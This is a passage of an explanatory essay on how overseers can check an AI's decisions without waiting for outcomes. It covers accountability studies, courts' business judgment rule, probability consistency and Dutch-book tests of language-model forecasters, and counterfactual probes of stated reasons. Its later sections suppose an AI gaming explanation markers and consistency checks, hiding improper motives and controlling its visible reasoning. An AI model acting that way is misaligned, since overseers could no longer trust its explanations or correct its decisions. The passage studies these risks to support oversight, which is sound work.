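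Earlier experiments suggest that the effect of accountability depends on the task. According to *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), judging people on process consistently led to better judgments than judging them on results in fairly simple tasks, but not in more complex ones where people have to consider combinations of clues. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no effect from having people justify their process. In *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), holding people accountable generally did not help on tasks that involved a lot of chance, and sometimes made performance worse.

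### How courts judge decisions that end badly

Courts face the same problem when shareholders sue a company's directors over a loss, because knowing how the decision turned out can bias judges' view of it. Delaware courts, which decide many such cases, apply the business judgment rule, under which they look mainly at how the directors decided. Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, explains that courts will not second-guess directors who "employed a rational process and considered all material information reasonably available", even if the decision later looks stupid.

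Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, applied similar reasoning to a loss of about $250 million. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid that amount after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders argued that the board had failed to supervise employees. The record showed that lawyers had advised the board that the contracts were legal, outside auditors had found no material weakness in the company's controls, and the company had repeatedly tightened its rules. Allen concluded that neither the board's failure to predict the consequences nor the size of the loss implied a breach of duty.

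The protection applies only when there is a decision process to examine. A Delaware court treated a case over Disney's hiring and dismissal of an executive differently because shareholders alleged that the directors had exercised no business judgment at all. At that stage, the judge was deciding whether the allegations raised a serious question, not whether they were true.

This standard is deliberately lenient. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, the test for whether directors informed themselves properly is gross negligence, which covers reckless indifference and actions "without the bounds of reason". That test may be suitable for deciding who should pay damages, but the 62% and 60% job-training policies would both pass it easily. An overseer can still focus, as the courts do, on what the decision-maker knew at the time. If an AI had to record which facts it considered before each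 assignment, an auditor could later see whether it had checked that a training provider was accredited, even if no applicant had yet been harmed.

### Checks that need no results

An overseer can also test whether an AI's forecasts fit together. Suppose the AI makes four statements about Dana and the welding course:

- She has an 80% chance of completing it.
- If she completes it, she has a 70% chance of finding work.
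- If she drops out, she has a 30% chance.
- Overall, she has a 70% chance of finding work.

The first three statements imply an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, so the last one can't also be right. The overseer knows this before Dana starts the course, but can't tell from the arithmetic which of the four numbers is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into automatic tests. Four of them are:

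| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

A forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election breaks the first kind of rule. Someone who bet against both parties at those odds would profit whichever won. Paleka and colleagues use the size of this guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent the forecasts are.

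Betting also provides a complete test of consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. If a computer searches all possible bets and finds no sure profit, no other test of the same probabilities can find a contradiction.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to forecasts of share prices. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the next day's return would be a small loss, and a 38.33% chance that it would be a small gain. In a separate conversation, it gave an 81.67% chance that the return would be one or the other, although the first two numbers add up to only 78.33%. A trader could buy a $1 bet on each of the first two events for $0.7833 in total, and sell a $1 bet on the combined event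 for $0.8167:

| Next day's return | Trader collects | Trader pays out | Profit including the initial $0.0334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | $1 | $1 | $0.0334 |
| Small gain | $1 | $1 | $0.0334 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | $0.0334 |

The three $1 bets therefore yield a certain profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar of stakes.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a share and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model to about 20 cents for the least. Questions that linked two shares or several days produced more contradictions than questions about one share on one day.

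Models do better on easier tests. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple checks, one of which was whether a model gives Bitcoin a higher chance of passing $200,000 than of passing $220,000. But a system can contradict itself even when each part gives a plausible answer. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes forecasts from several language models for the party that would win New York's 2026 election for governor. The three possible outcomes received 83%, 26% and 24%, which adds up to 133%. An agency that used one model to forecast course completion and another to forecast employment could have the same problem.

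### What consistency can't prove

Consistent forecasts can be badly wrong. Suppose the AI mixes up the two halves of the applicants, giving the stronger half a 42% chance of work and the weaker half 82%. Its average is still 62%, and all its other probabilities could fit together. Its expected Brier score would be 0.3556, much worse than the 0.2356 it would get by saying 62% for everyone. As with calibration, a forecaster can pass a consistency test without knowing anything about individual applicants.

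Consistency tends to go with accuracy among existing models. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the link depends on the consistency rule. Violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke this rule more were, if anything, better forecasters. Some of the overall link probably arises because more capable models are better at both.

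A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of the small model GPT-4o mini to bring them closer to satisfying particular consistency rules. The adjusted forecasts followed those rules more closely, but they did not reliably follow other rules more closely or become more accurate. A model that always forecast 50% would also satisfy several of the rules.

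Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency somewhat. After Chandak and colleagues trained their forecaster on real outcomes, without targeting consistency, the profit a trader could make from its contradictions fell by 15%. However, its performance on the negation rule got worse.

A contradiction between an AI's forecasts is useful to an overseer mainly as a reason to look closer. It shows that at least one number is wrong, without waiting for outcomes. Finding no contradictions is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, particularly if the AI has only a few simple ones to reconcile.

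### When an AI learns to satisfy the test

The Explanation Quality Markers worked on people who did not know about them. An AI trained to score well on them could learn to produce the patterns without the judgment that usually goes with them.

Suppose half of an AI's assignments are well reasoned, and 80% of those cite the success rates of similar applicants, compared with 20% of the poorly reasoned ones. An assignment that cites success rates then has an 80% chance of being well reasoned. If training teaches the AI to cite success rates every time without improving its reasoning, that chance falls to 50%. The citations then no longer help identify good reasoning, even though the explanations look better overall.

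Karvetski and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations and don't show that the patterns cause accuracy. But they did find that forecasters whom the tournament had randomly assigned to training in probability used more statistical reasoning and more facts. That shows people can learn to write in these patterns, but an overseer would also have to check whether their forecasts improved. The process group in the accountability experiment illustrates the need for that check, although its members never learned the exact formula behind their scores. An AI in training can learn what the formula rewards by trying thousands of explanations.

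Consistency checks have the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random or having a second AI look for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. Either method would make it harder for an AI to prepare for particular tests, but the AI could still become consistently wrong.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

An explanation may also have little to do with how the decision was made. Karvetski and colleagues note that forecasters leave out reasons that are hard to put into words, and sometimes justify a forecast after making it. Even a fabricated explanation can predict accuracy if good forecasters also write good justifications. But an overseer who wants to know why the AI sent Dana to welding needs the actual reason.

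The text that AI models write while working on a problem, as opposed to an explanation they give afterwards, is often informative about their reasoning. But by 2026 leading models could solve many hard problems without writing out the steps, and they could partly control what their visible reasoning showed when asked to. Signs of a bad motive in that text are therefore much stronger evidence that the motive exists than a lack of signs is evidence that it doesn't.

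Suppose the AI makes 10% of its assignments for an improper reason, such as choosing courses that report flattering results. If its written reasoning reveals this in 60% of those cases, finding no improper reason in the text lowers the probability that there was one from 10% to about 4%. If the reasoning reveals it in 20% of those cases, the probability falls only to about 8%.

Overseers can test an AI's stated reasons by changing the facts it was given. If the AI says it chose welding because of Dana's test results, the overseer can alter those results in a copy of her file and see whether the choice changes. The overseer can also alter something the AI did not mention, such as her age. If that changes the choice, the explanation was incomplete. Irrelevant details are worth testing too, because Andrews and Sarkar found that adding information with no bearing on share prices could make a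 model's forecasts about ten times as inconsistent.

The overseer can run these experiments on the AI without employment results and repeat them as often as necessary. They show which facts influence the choice, but not whether the AI is right to rely on them.

### Reasoning the overseer can't follow

An overseer who trusts only clear explanations may reject some of the best decisions. In a study by Zong and colleagues, the top forecasters' writing was harder to read than the worst forecasters'. The top forecasters also made more uncertain statements, which an impatient reader might mistake for weak reasoning. An AI that combines hundreds of small clues may have no short explanation for its decision.

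In job training, rejecting choices whose reasoning reviewers can't follow could remove the better policy's whole advantage. Suppose the two policies choose the same course for 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, the better policy makes unusual choices that raise these applicants' success rate from 40% to 60%. Those choices account for the entire gap between the policies' overall success rates of 62% and 60%. If reviewers reject all of those choices, the agency ends up with the 60% policy, even though the reviewers are satisfied with the explanation for every decision.

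The agency could settle such a dispute with a trial limited to applicants for whom the reviewers reject the AI's choice, deciding at random whose judgment to follow. Detecting a 20-point gap among these applicants would take about 95 for each option, compared with 9,300 for each policy in a trial that includes everyone. If one case in ten is disputed, the agency would need about 1,900 applicants to find enough disputed cases. The reduction would be smaller if the AI's advantage came from slight improvements spread over many applicants.

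If the unusual choices could seriously harm people, the agency might reasonably refuse to try any that come without an explanation. It would give up some expected placements to protect against a disaster that a trial of 190 people would probably miss.

### When reasoning adds to results

Process evidence helps most when results are few, late or very noisy. Suppose reviewers who don't know the results compare pairs of assignments, one from each policy, and prefer the one from the better policy 70% of the time. If their judgments are independent, about 47 pairs are enough to detect this preference at 5% significance and 80% power, a tiny fraction of the number of employment results the agency would need.

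But those 47 pairs show only which policy the reviewers prefer. If the reviewers favored long explanations and the worse policy wrote longer ones, they could prefer that policy in 70% of pairs, and the evidence would look just as strong. No number of further reviews would expose the mistake. The agency has to use actual results to find out whether the assignments its reviewers prefer are better.

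The agency could do this with a trial that randomly follows or overrides the choices that reviewers rate highly. Randomising is important because it may be easier to write convincing explanations for applicants who are easy to place. If following those choices raised the success rate from 60% to 65%, the agency would need about 1,500 applicants in each group to detect the difference. That is a large trial, but the agency could then use the same reviewers to compare many later policies without repeating the full trial each time.

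Karvetski and colleagues tested the markers only on forecasting, so the markers may not work for job assignments, and they may stop working once an AI has trained on them. An agency could keep some markers out of training and check them against fresh results whenever it changes the AI. If it has plenty of quick results for the current system, it should give them more weight than the explanations, because in the tournament past accuracy was the better guide to forecasters. For a new system with no record, or for a harm too rare to appear in a trial, explanations may be the only evidence available before the decision takes effect.
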